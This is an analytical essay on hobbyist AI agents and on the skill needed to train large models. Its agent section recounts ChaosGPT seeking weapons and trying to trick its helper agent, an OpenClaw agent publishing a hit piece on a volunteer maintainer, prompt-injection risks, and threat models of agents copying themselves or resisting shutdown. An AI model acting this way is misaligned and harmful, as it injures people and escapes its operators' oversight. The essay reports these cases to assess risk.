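Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). The user typed in a name, a character and some goals for the agent, and the software called one of OpenAI's models in a loop. Auto-GPT was free, but OpenAI charged for every call.

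Six days later, an unnamed user posted a video of a modified copy called ChaosGPT. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the user had cast it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Fox News listed its five goals:

- destroy humanity
- establish global dominance
- cause chaos and destruction
- control humanity through manipulation
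- attain immortality

The user also switched on "continuous mode", in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. The video included a warning, quoted in Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'*, that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and start other agents. Its first plan, as Futurism describes it, was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results and include the weapons in its long-term strategy. The search led it to the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It started a helper agent to research weapons, but the helper replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the helper into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching Google.

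It also had a Twitter account. In one tweet it asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and in another it called for the elimination of humanity. When VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) appeared, these two tweets were the agent's only effect on the world, and the account had 19 followers. The video had over 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. A few days later the account began trying to recruit internet personalities. The Decoder noted that the agent's plan for manipulating people included staying within the law.

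Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says GPT-3.5. Futurism and Fox News associate Auto-GPT with GPT-4, but they are describing the software in general, not this run. VICE mentions GPT-3.5 only as the model behind ChaosGPT's helper. GPT-3.5 therefore has the most direct support, though The Decoder may have confused the main agent with its helper. Which model it used matters little, because even GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes.

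The helper's refusal probably came from OpenAI's safety training. A model without that training might have cooperated, but ChaosGPT would only have gained more search results about bombs and would still have had no way to build or acquire a weapon.

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a Seattle venture capital firm who wasn't a professional programmer, built another early agent, BabyAGI. He had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a start-up co-founder, so he tried to automate the whole company with GPT-4. He then decided that the result worked better as a general tool for carrying out tasks. Nakajima told Kahn that he was new to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and was surprised when other people started running his program.

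The first version of BabyAGI only planned tasks and didn't carry them out. Within weeks, other developers had written versions that acted on the internet, and users were running them to find sales leads. BabyAGI shows how easily an individual can start an agent project and how little control they have over what others add to it. At the time, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought the most immediate risk from such agents was that users would run up a large bill with OpenAI.

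### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in Wellington, New Zealand, built Truth Terminal in 2024. He had been running an experiment in which chatbots talked to each other in endless loops, and one conversation, with some goading from him, produced a mock scripture about an obscene internet meme. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that Ayrey then fine-tuned one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on transcripts of his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus, in which he tried to get Claude to say things it shouldn't.

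The base model had 70 billion parameters. Truth Terminal first posted on 17 June 2024, so it must have started with a version of Llama older than 3.1, which Meta released in late July. The most likely candidate is Llama 3, which came out in April, but Llama 2 also came in a 70-billion-parameter size. Some accounts identify the model as Llama 3.1, and Ayrey could have switched to it later.

The fine-tuning would have been well within a hobbyist's budget. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey estimates that he used about 500 megabytes of data. At four bytes per token, that is 125 million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost just over $100 at late-2026 rental prices.

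Ayrey asked Truth Terminal what it wanted and tried to arrange it, rather than giving it a single task. The model could read its social-media feed and draft posts, but it couldn't publish anything without him. If a draft was truly horrible, he generated more and chose one that he thought reflected what the model was trying to say. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. Ayrey also controlled its money, so the model couldn't send cryptocurrency to the many people who tried to trick it into doing so.

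In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of a large venture capital firm, began a public conversation with Truth Terminal. The account posted requests for money for hardware, technical help and a stipend for Ayrey, and mentioned "a chance to escape into the wild". Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Ayrey says Andreessen first checked privately that the bot was autonomous. It is unclear what convinced him, given how involved Ayrey was.

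The larger sums came from a cryptocurrency that neither Ayrey nor the model had created. On 10 October an anonymous account replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to a new token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Ayrey asked the model several times whether it endorsed the token, got consistent answers, and approved a post endorsing it. Speculators sent free tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet, hoping for more publicity. When the price reached $0.52, the wallet's 1.93 million GOAT tokens were worth $1 million. Walker gives two figures for the wallet's peak value in 2025, about $50 million and $66 million.

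GOAT's total value once exceeded $1 billion but had fallen to about $80 million by October 2025, so anyone who bought at the peak and held on lost over 90% of their money. In October 2024, criminals took over Ayrey's personal account and used it to promote their own token. Buyers cared a great deal about whether Truth Terminal was autonomous. Lazar says the price plunged when somebody decided that a spelling mistake in one of its posts proved a person had written it.

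The same doubt led members of Nous Research, a small AI company, and a group of cryptocurrency developers to build TEE_HEE, an agent whose social-media account its own makers could not use. They ran its software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The setup worked as follows:

1. The developers gave the software the passwords to an email account and an X account.
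2. Inside the protected environment, the software generated new passwords and changed both accounts to use them.
3. It removed phone numbers, connected apps and open logins, so that nobody could recover the X account from outside.
4. The hardware produced a signed certificate, which outsiders could use to check that the agent was running the published code.

From then on, TEE_HEE posted every half hour. It also held the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Its exclusive control of its accounts was temporary, because the developers had programmed it to give up the passwords after seven days. It had no control over the machines it needed to operate. The developers could cut the power to its computer at any time, and its language model ran elsewhere, through a commercial service. The experiment required people willing to do careful work to lock themselves out, but it didn't require an especially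 capable model.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In November 2025, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw, which was first named Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Ma (2026), in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*, quotes him as saying that he built it to help "manage his digital life". OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read files, write emails, manage a calendar and shop online. Owners describe its character and duties in ordinary text files and connect it to one or more models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, 2026).

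The security company Palo Alto Networks warned in January 2026 that, to work as designed, OpenClaw needs access to a user's passwords, browser history and every file on the system. Its main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if its owner had written them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An OpenClaw agent has all three, and a hidden instruction can also stay in its long-term memory and take effect later.

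People installed OpenClaw anyway, and attackers took advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that researchers found 14 malicious add-ons on OpenClaw's download site within days. The add-ons looked like cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the user's computer, and one reached the site's front page. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* reports that over 1,800 installations were leaking passwords and other sensitive data, though this figure comes from an AI-generated summary.

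On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site on which only AI agents were supposed to post. He said he had left all the coding to AI. Within three days the site had, by its own count, 1.5 million agents. In some posts, agents called for human extinction, announced new religions or asked for private channels that people couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy called the site "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" but also a computer security nightmare.

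The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change nearly everything in Moltbook's database. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how Wiz's researchers found a database key in the site's public code within minutes. Such keys are harmless if the database has rules about who may see which rows, but Moltbook had no such rules. The researchers could see login tokens for all 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other services. They could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for thousands of agents to read. Moltbook fixed the problems in just over three hours, with help from Wiz.

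The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The number of real agents is still unclear, because the site put no limit on registrations and people could post directly while posing as agents. One Wiz researcher said he could register a million agents in minutes. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Later counts are just as hard to interpret. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a homepage with a claimed total of over 2.8 million agents, while *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports over 200,000 agents verified by a human. The second number better measures real use, but verification shows only that a person claimed the agent, not that the agent writes its own posts.

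Real agents on Moltbook were also less independent than they looked. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joins by installing instructions from the site, which tell it to download another file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. The file suggests checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting, and encourages the agent to "be the friend who shows up". Much of the socializing that looked spontaneous was therefore scheduled. Whoever controlled that file could also send new instructions to every participating agent within half an hour.

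According to Nolan, the most frightening posts, conversations about exterminating humanity, appear to have been largely fake, so they are weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. Moltbook did have more ordinary abuse. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a report that found 506 attempts at prompt injection and classed 19.3% of the site's content as unregulated cryptocurrency activity. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and Meta bought Moltbook in March, so the people behind both projects soon had the backing of large companies.

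### An agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent attacked a person's reputation, apparently without anyone telling it to. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected it. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that the project had been getting so many poor AI-written submissions that it now required a human who understood the code to be involved in each one. The agent responded by publishing a blog post that accused him of prejudice and linking to it under the rejected submission, as Willison recorded.

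The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. According to The Decoder, most of his messages to it were as short as "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want". He claimed he hadn't ordered the blog post or read it before publication. He said that when the agent told him about the negative reaction, he advised it to act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the post appeared and has not explained why.

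Nobody else can confirm how little the operator did, and he had an obvious reason to play down his role. But the agent's personality file, which he published, supports his account to some extent. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked, with none of the usual tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. His Shamblog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and calls it a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour outside a laboratory. If the operator is telling the truth, this case most resembles a small loss of control of any described here, because a person gave an agent a harmless goal and it tried to get past an obstacle by harming someone.

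### Why limited harm so far is little reassurance

In these episodes, thousands of people recklessly gave agents access to their private accounts, often despite public warnings, because the agents were useful or fun. Only one builder told an agent to destroy humanity, and that person may have been joking for an audience. Press coverage favours strange cases, so nobody can estimate from it what share of hobbyists would give such an instruction. Still, Yudkowsky's and Bergal's argument depends only on there being a few such people, or careless people whose agents do harm by accident.

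The harm stayed small for different reasons in each case, and better models would remove some of those reasons.

| Agent | What limited the harm | Effect of a much more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | The model couldn't turn a goal into an effective plan | Removes the limit |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey approved each post and controlled the money | The limit remains unless the model can manipulate him |
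| TEE_HEE | The agent depended on one computer, which its makers could switch off | Removes the limit if the agent can copy itself elsewhere |
| Moltbook agents | Most had modest tasks, and people ran many of the accounts | Leaves the tasks alone, but makes hijacked agents more dangerous |
| MJ Rathbun | The agent could only publish an insulting post | Gives it more effective ways to put pressure on people |

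The weakness of the models explains ChaosGPT's failure better than it explains the limited harm from agents in 2026. The best models that OpenClaw users could connect to in February had time horizons of about 12 hours, roughly 200 times GPT-4's. Those agents could do real work, but their owners mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. Safe behavior on such tasks is weak evidence of what an equally capable agent would do with ChaosGPT's instructions.

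Human involvement is a fragile safeguard too. Ayrey called full autonomy "irresponsible", but he also told CIP that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. The makers of TEE_HEE worked hard to remove the kind of control that Ayrey kept. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped his agent at any time but didn't for six days.

Thousands of people have now run agents without a catastrophe, which suggests that the risk from any one of them is small, but their combined risk could still be large. Suppose that 17,000 owners each ran the same independent risk *p*. The chance of no catastrophe would be (1 − *p*)¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 5,700. If no catastrophe occurred, we could be fairly confident that the true risk per owner was lower than that. But if it were only slightly lower, the next 17,000 owners would still have nearly a 95% chance of causing at least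 one catastrophe.

The calculation also applies only to the models those owners were using. If an agent must be able to support itself and resist shutdown before it can cause a catastrophe, then *p* is practically zero for every model below that level, no matter how many people run one or how recklessly. A million more uneventful runs of a weak model would be almost no evidence about a model above that level.

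Most of these builders also depended on companies that could have stopped them. ChaosGPT called OpenAI's service for every step, and OpenClaw users commonly connect their agents to closed models. In 2023 the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that hobbyists might one day run such agents on free models as good as GPT-4. They now can, and OpenClaw works with any language model. If someone runs it on an open-weight model at home, no model provider can block the agent or shut it down.

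## What failed training runs show about the skill required

None of these hobbyists had to train a large model from scratch. Anyone who does will see machines break, numbers overflow and data arrive in a bad order. Some mistakes make the model worse without stopping the run or producing an error message. Published papers usually mention these problems only briefly, but a few teams have released detailed notes on them.

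### OPT-175B's two months

One of the fullest accounts concerns OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta built to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on 992 A100 chips for about two months, and Meta also published the engineers' 114-page logbook. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. They removed more than 100 machines in total. Because that is far more than the number of manual restarts, *OPT* estimates that the software also restarted the run automatically at least 70 times.

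*Lessons from OPT logbook*, a reader's notes on the OPT project, puts the computing time at 34 to 35 days. The run took two months, nearly twice that long, so for over 40% of the time the chips were idle or doing work the engineers later threw away. The lost time averages about six hours for each of the roughly 105 hardware restarts, though other problems caused some of it.

Meta had become much better at recovering from failures by the time it trained Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Even so, useful training took up more than 90% of the time. To lose less than 10% at that failure rate, a team has about 18 minutes per interruption to find the fault, restart the run and redo the work since the last checkpoint,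 which is only realistic if software does nearly all of it.

Smaller teams can now automate much of the recovery from interrupted training runs too. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a new cluster where the job had to be resubmitted by hand after every error, but notes that standard scheduling software can do this automatically. Marin, an open lab that publishes its experiments, began training a 32-billion-parameter model on cheap Google chips that could be reclaimed at any time. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), on the Google Open Source Blog, reports that recovery from those interruptions was nearly automatic.

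### How Meta's engineers handled a divergence

Broken machines are easy to recognize, but OPT-175B's loss also diverged at times for reasons that had no obvious connection to the hardware. Knowing how the model stored its numbers helps explain what the engineers did.

OPT-175B used FP16, a 16-bit format that can't represent anything above 65,504 and rounds anything below about 0.00000003 to zero. Gradients, the numbers the software uses to adjust each parameter, are often very small. To keep them from being rounded to zero, the software multiplies the loss by a large scaling factor, which enlarges every gradient equally, then divides the gradients by the same factor before adjusting the parameters. If a gradient overflows, the software typically discards that step and halves the factor. A factor that starts at 65,536 would fall below 1 after 17 overflows in a row.

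Zhang and colleagues dealt with a divergence roughly as follows:

1. The loss rose and didn't come back down.
2. The engineers checked other measurements. They had noticed that divergences tended to coincide with the scaling factor crashing to zero and with a spike in the activations, the numbers that the model's last layer produces.
3. This pattern suggested that numbers inside the model were growing out of control, so that no scaling factor could prevent an overflow.
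4. They looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations had shrunk.
5. They restarted from that checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller, and the run recovered.

An engineer who went back to the latest checkpoint might have restored a model that was already becoming unstable. Other remedies worked less well. The team tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Zhang and colleagues report only a correlation between the warning signs and the divergences, so they had a workable fix but could not fully explain the divergences.

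Other teams of the time had similar problems and fixed them differently. The BigScience workshop, which Hugging Face started to build an open version of GPT-3, practised on a model with 104 billion parameters. The practice model took about 2,000 steps to recover from one huge spike, and more often it didn't recover at all. Changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, usually just moved the problem elsewhere. An extra normalization step after the model's first layer helped a lot, but engineers could add it only at the start of a run. BigScience's final model, BLOOM, took dozens of contributors a year to prepare and train, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The developers of GLM-130B, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, steadied their model by shrinking the gradient of its first layer to a tenth of its size.

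A builder in 2026 can avoid most FP16 trouble by using BF16, another 16-bit format, with three more bits for range and three fewer for precision. Its largest number has 39 digits, so overflow is rarely a concern. But developers who want faster training are moving to formats with fewer bits. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* warns that careless conversion can cap large values and round small ones to zero.

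### How failures grow with the number of chips

When hundreds of chips share one model, a single failure usually stops them all. *CPR* (2020), which examined training jobs for recommendation systems, found that the average time between failures falls in proportion to the number of machines:

time between failures of a run = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

Llama 3's training averaged one interruption per 49,500 chip-hours, or about 5.6 years of running a single chip. The table applies that rate to runs of other sizes.

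| Chips | Example | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Karpathy's *nanochat* | 8 months |
| 64 | A small group's cluster | 1 month |
| 384 | Hugging Face's SmolLM3 | 5 days |
| 992 | OPT-175B | 2 days |
| 6,300 | GPT-4's computation in three months | 8 hours |
| 16,000 | Llama 3 405B | 3 hours |

The table's figures are probably optimistic for a small builder. OPT-175B had a hardware restart about every 14 hours, while the table implies one every two days. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is six times as often as the table implies. Failure rates also change over time. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold.

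The difference between the two failure rates doesn't matter much for a hobbyist. A two-hour *nanochat* run has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of an interruption at Llama 3's rate and 1 in 500 at the higher one, so a person could reproduce GPT-2 a hundred times and probably never have to recover from a hardware failure. A small venture that rented 6,300 chips for three months to match GPT-4's computation would have to recover about 275 times at the lower rate and nearly 1,700 times at the higher one, and experience with *nanochat* would not have prepared its engineers to do that.

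Large models also have to be divided among chips, which creates a problem that small runs avoid. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the work of a layer that is too big or too slow for one chip, each holding a slice of it. If one chip fails, the others in its group can't continue normally. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* calculates that when a cluster of 32,000 chips works in groups of 64, losing 0.1% of the chips makes about 6% of the cluster unavailable.

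Some lessons from small runs carry over to large ones. In *CPR*'s data, jobs were much more likely to fail right at the start than later, probably because users had made mistakes such as entering the wrong settings. A hobbyist can make and learn from those mistakes on eight chips.

### Marin's loss spikes

Experience with other model sizes can also mislead. Marin's team had trained an 8-billion-parameter model and run a 70-billion-parameter trial, both stable, so in 2025 they used much the same recipe for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the loss spiked repeatedly. Some people they asked for advice said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team kept going because the loss always recovered quickly and the model was well ahead of their earlier ones.

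Safeguards limited the size of each adjustment and skipped steps that looked abnormal, but at best they made the spikes milder. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes had become unavoidable. Rebuilding the training algorithm's record of past updates helped for only a few thousand steps, and replacing the algorithm also failed.

The team finally changed the model by adding QK-Norm. When a language model processes a token, it compares a list of numbers called a query with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. The resulting scores determine how much attention each earlier token gets. If two tokens score 1 and 2, they get 27% and 73% of the attention. If the numbers in the queries and keys all grow tenfold, the scores become 100 and 200, and the second token gets nearly all the attention. Small changes in the parameters can then have abrupt effects. QK-Norm keeps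 the queries and keys at a controlled size before the model compares them. Adding it in the middle of the run raised the loss at first, but the model recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the spikes disappeared.

Marin's team had already considered this remedy, QK-Norm, which reports from Google DeepMind and the developers of the open model OLMo had recommended for large models. The team blames "some hubris" from its earlier success for leaving it out. It also notes that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama models without QK-Norm, so a team with different settings might not have needed it.

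Deciding when to stop a run is just as hard. The OLMo team saw a series of quick spikes while training *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* and let the run continue because it always recovered. They later concluded that the model had probably started from a bad set of random numbers. Restarting wastes the compute already used if the spikes would have caused only a brief delay, but continuing wastes even more if they are the first sign of a divergence. Marin also continued its run on similar evidence, with a much worse result.

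Training can also fail on small models. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding* describes a one-billion-parameter model trained without the usual information about word order. The loss spiked and never recovered, and the same thing happened at about the same point in training with a different random seed. The paper that introduced the idea reported no such problem, perhaps because its experiments were very small.

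### Errors that don't stop the run

Marin's next problems came from data. Near the end of training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest of its rivals on GSM8k, a test of school mathematics. The team found that they had accidentally trained it on the test's questions. They had already changed their software to drop the file containing them, but the cluster still held an old copy. Training on test questions normally raises a score, but these were in a different format, and the model fit that format so closely that it did poorly on the standard one.

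The order of the data was wrong too. To shuffle cheaply, Marin's software calculated which item to read at step *x* with the formula

item = (a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items. Every item comes up once, but if *a* is 3, for example, the software reads items 0, 3, 6 and 9 in turn, which may all come from the same source. The team became suspicious when the training loss suddenly shifted while the loss on separate test text stayed the same. They went back and repeated the last stage with a better shuffle and different maths data. The score on GSM8k rose from 55% to 69%, and the score on a programming test from 29% to 43%. The repeated stage covered about 1.07 trillion tokens, which takes two-thirds of the computation used for GPT-3.

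Hugging Face had an even less visible fault in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that it trained on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100s. The team had tested its design carefully on runs of 100 billion tokens, but the full run slowed sharply within hours, partly because the 24 terabytes of data overloaded the shared storage. Some slowdowns remained after the engineers moved the data onto each machine. They reproduced these on a single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware, and traced them to a data-loading program that built an index too large for long runs. Replacing that program made the loss noisier. This reminded the team of a shuffling bug from a few years before, and they found that a single long file of poor code could fill a whole batch.

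The relaunched run then looked healthy for two days. The loss fell smoothly and test scores improved. But the engineers had kept checkpoints from SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, and at about one trillion tokens they saw that the new model was doing worse than the smaller one had at the same stage. They found the reason like this:

1. They had already tested the changes to the model's design and data, so they suspected the training software.
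2. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism. SmolLM2 had fitted on one chip, but SmolLM3's layers were split between two.
3. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's settings twice, once with the split and once without. The split version was consistently worse.
4. In the code, they found that both chips used the same random seed, so the two halves of each layer started with the same supposedly random numbers.
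5. They gave each chip a different seed and repeated the comparison, and the difference disappeared.

The engineers found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores and fixed it with a couple of lines of code. They then restarted from the beginning, losing about two days of computing on 384 chips, worth nearly $60,000 at late-2026 prices. A team training its first model would have had no SmolLM2 to compare it with, and would probably have finished the run with a mediocre model without knowing that anything had gone wrong.

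Leading companies may have had similar trouble, but the evidence is only hearsay. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post based partly on a conversation with an unnamed source, claims that a rounding error delayed the original training of GPT-4. When many chips add up their gradients in FP16, small contributions can be lost to rounding. Above 2,048, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so a program that starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times gets stuck at 2,048, even though each addition looks valid and nothing overflows.

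The same post describes models made of specialized sub-networks in which a later word can affect how the model processes an earlier one. During training, this gives the model information it won't have when it writes text one word at a time. The source expected such faults to keep appearing at each new scale, even after engineers had fixed the known ones.

### Which lessons a newcomer can copy

Many of these teams' discoveries are now in public software or written guides. SmolLM3's seed fix is in Hugging Face's code. *QK-Norm* calls that technique relatively popular but cautions that the best available comparison also changed other things. Marin's team adopted z-loss, a small penalty on the size of the model's outputs, after the loss began to rise late in their 8-billion-parameter run, as *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* records. They then used it throughout their 32-billion-parameter run. Course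 slides in Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teach students to fix the seeds and the order of the data so that they can repeat a run exactly.

| Problem | What code or guides now supply | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Broken machines | Automatic restarts, checkpoints, advice to keep a spare machine ready | Finding the cause when a run slows down without stopping |
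| Overflow | BF16, automatic scaling | Choosing where fewer bits are safe |
| Loss spikes | QK-Norm, z-loss, limits on each adjustment | Deciding whether to continue, go back or start again |
| Bad data | Tested shuffles, scripts that look for test questions | Recognizing that an odd score comes from the data |
| Silent bugs | Fixes for known bugs, advice to test early | Knowing how good the model should be by now |

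Engineers have also written a good deal about the decisions in the right-hand column, but reading about a decision doesn't give someone the experience of having made it several times. Hugging Face says that nobody fully understands why training becomes unstable, and that even a team that has trained a dozen models will meet new problems. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* examines the saved checkpoints of one of Ai2's own models but offers only possible causes for its instability.

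Hugging Face nevertheless thinks that two or three people could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today if they had enough computing power. That seems plausible for people who have done it before. Its engineers say they recognized one bug from an earlier project and found another by comparing the new model with their previous one. Hugging Face advises teams to train a new model every few months because they improve with practice, but few small builders can afford to do that at a useful scale.

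Teams can improve quickly, though. Marin publicly predicted the final loss of a 129-billion-parameter model before training began, and the actual loss was slightly lower than predicted (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A year earlier, Marin had been struggling with spikes in a much smaller model. A run that matches its forecast could still have a fault like Marin's leaked test questions, but a forecast gives engineers something to compare the run with from its first day.

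### How fast know-how spreads

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut argues that the skill to build AGI won't stay with a few companies for long, and may be widespread already. By 2021, he says, he could see a plausible research path to general AI, and later developments such as agents and reinforcement learning for reasoning were predictable in outline. In his view, most capable engineers trail the leading developers only because they lack money for computing power and the intention to build AGI. He lists several ways in which followers catch up, in rough order of importance:

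- Models and training methods leak, thieves steal them, or developers release them.
- Followers distil leading models.
- Computing power gets cheaper.
- More data becomes available.
- Researchers publish papers and blog posts.
- People talk at conferences and parties.
- Experts move to other organizations.

The failed runs support part of this. When Marin's loss was spiking, a member of the OLMo team suggested skipping abnormal steps, and Marin copied OLMo's method. Meta AI released the OPT logbook partly to help newcomers. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how another team adapted SmolLM3's published recipe for the later stages of training and ran it on a single machine. None of these teams had to hire someone from a leading company or steal anything.

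But Sourbut himself says that a rough outline is not a finished design, and that researchers still had to experiment to find the working details. Those details took Meta and Marin a lot of time to work out. Marin's team had even read about the right technique and decided against it. The first two items on his list also spread models more than skill. Someone who downloads or steals a finished model benefits from the debugging without learning to do it, and will be no better prepared to train a more capable one.

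Attempts to replicate GPT-3 give some idea of how long the skill took to spread. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts 23 months from GPT-3's publication to the first successful, explicit attempt to replicate it, OPT-175B. The report's author has since said he would probably no longer count OPT-175B as a success, so the true figure may be longer. But DeepMind had built a better model within seven months, so at least one other company already had the skill. Rethink Priorities concludes that computing power was the main obstacle for those who tried, and expertise the second.

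It also estimates how far money could replace skill in 2022. A team with about $10 million for computing could have replicated GPT-3 with around four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. A team with only $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only three to seven leading labs had, because it could afford very few mistakes. Today's public code has probably lowered both requirements, and AI agents that debug training code may lower them further.

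A budget of $1 million still leaves a small group little room for mistakes. GPT-3's computation costs about $640,000 at late-2026 prices, so the budget covers only one full run. Rethink Priorities estimates that, with failed attempts and preliminary experiments included, the total computing cost was about 3.5 times that of the final run for OPT-175B and about four times for GPT-3. At those ratios, a small group would need $2.2 million to $2.6 million to train a model like GPT-3.

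## Whether AI assistants make up for missing skill

A builder who can't diagnose a failing training run can now ask a coding agent to do it. If agents are good enough at this, anyone can rent the skill they lack, just as they can rent chips, and the main remaining barrier is the cost of computation. Whether agents can make up for missing skill depends on how much of the work is writing and fixing code, and how much is deciding what to try and judging the results.

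### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released a program that lets an agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives the agent a simplified version of his nanochat project that runs on one GPU. A person writes instructions in a plain text file, and the agent works through this cycle:

1. It edits the training script, which is about 630 lines long. It may change anything in it, including the model's design.
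2. The script trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. Separate code, which the agent may not edit, measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen.
4. If the error fell, the agent keeps the change. If not, it discards it.
5. It tries something else.

The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. A hundred runs on a rented H100 cost about $25 at late-2026 prices, plus fees for the agent's own model.

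Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in about two days and found 20 changes that helped. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but the changes also helped a 24-layer one. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The improvement in the larger model is encouraging because tricks that work on small models often fail on larger ones. But the larger model still cost less than $50 to train, and GPT-3 took nearly 8,000 times as much computation.

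Most of the agent's work was routine. Karpathy said on Hacker News that without more specific instructions it seemed to default to something like hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings such as the learning rate). One critic replied that ordinary optimization software would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy knew where to find good ideas, and for the next round he told the agent to look in modded-nanoGPT, a similar project with many human contributors. The agent then wrote new code for several changes to the model's design, some of which helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

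### Cheap failures and noisy scores

An agent that fails 97% of the time can still make progress if each attempt is quick and cheap. Karpathy's agent needed about 35 attempts for each improvement. Each attempt took five minutes on one H100, so an improvement took about three hours and cost about $9. If each attempt took a day, an improvement would take five weeks. If each attempt required a full training run on the scale of GPT-3, an improvement would cost $22 million.

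The single score also means the agent doesn't have to judge its own work, but the score can be misleading. One Hacker News user pointed out that a change may speed up the first five minutes of training and leave the finished model worse. Random variation can also lead the agent to keep useless changes. If repeated timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the fastest of 100 useless changes will look about 0.75% faster on average.

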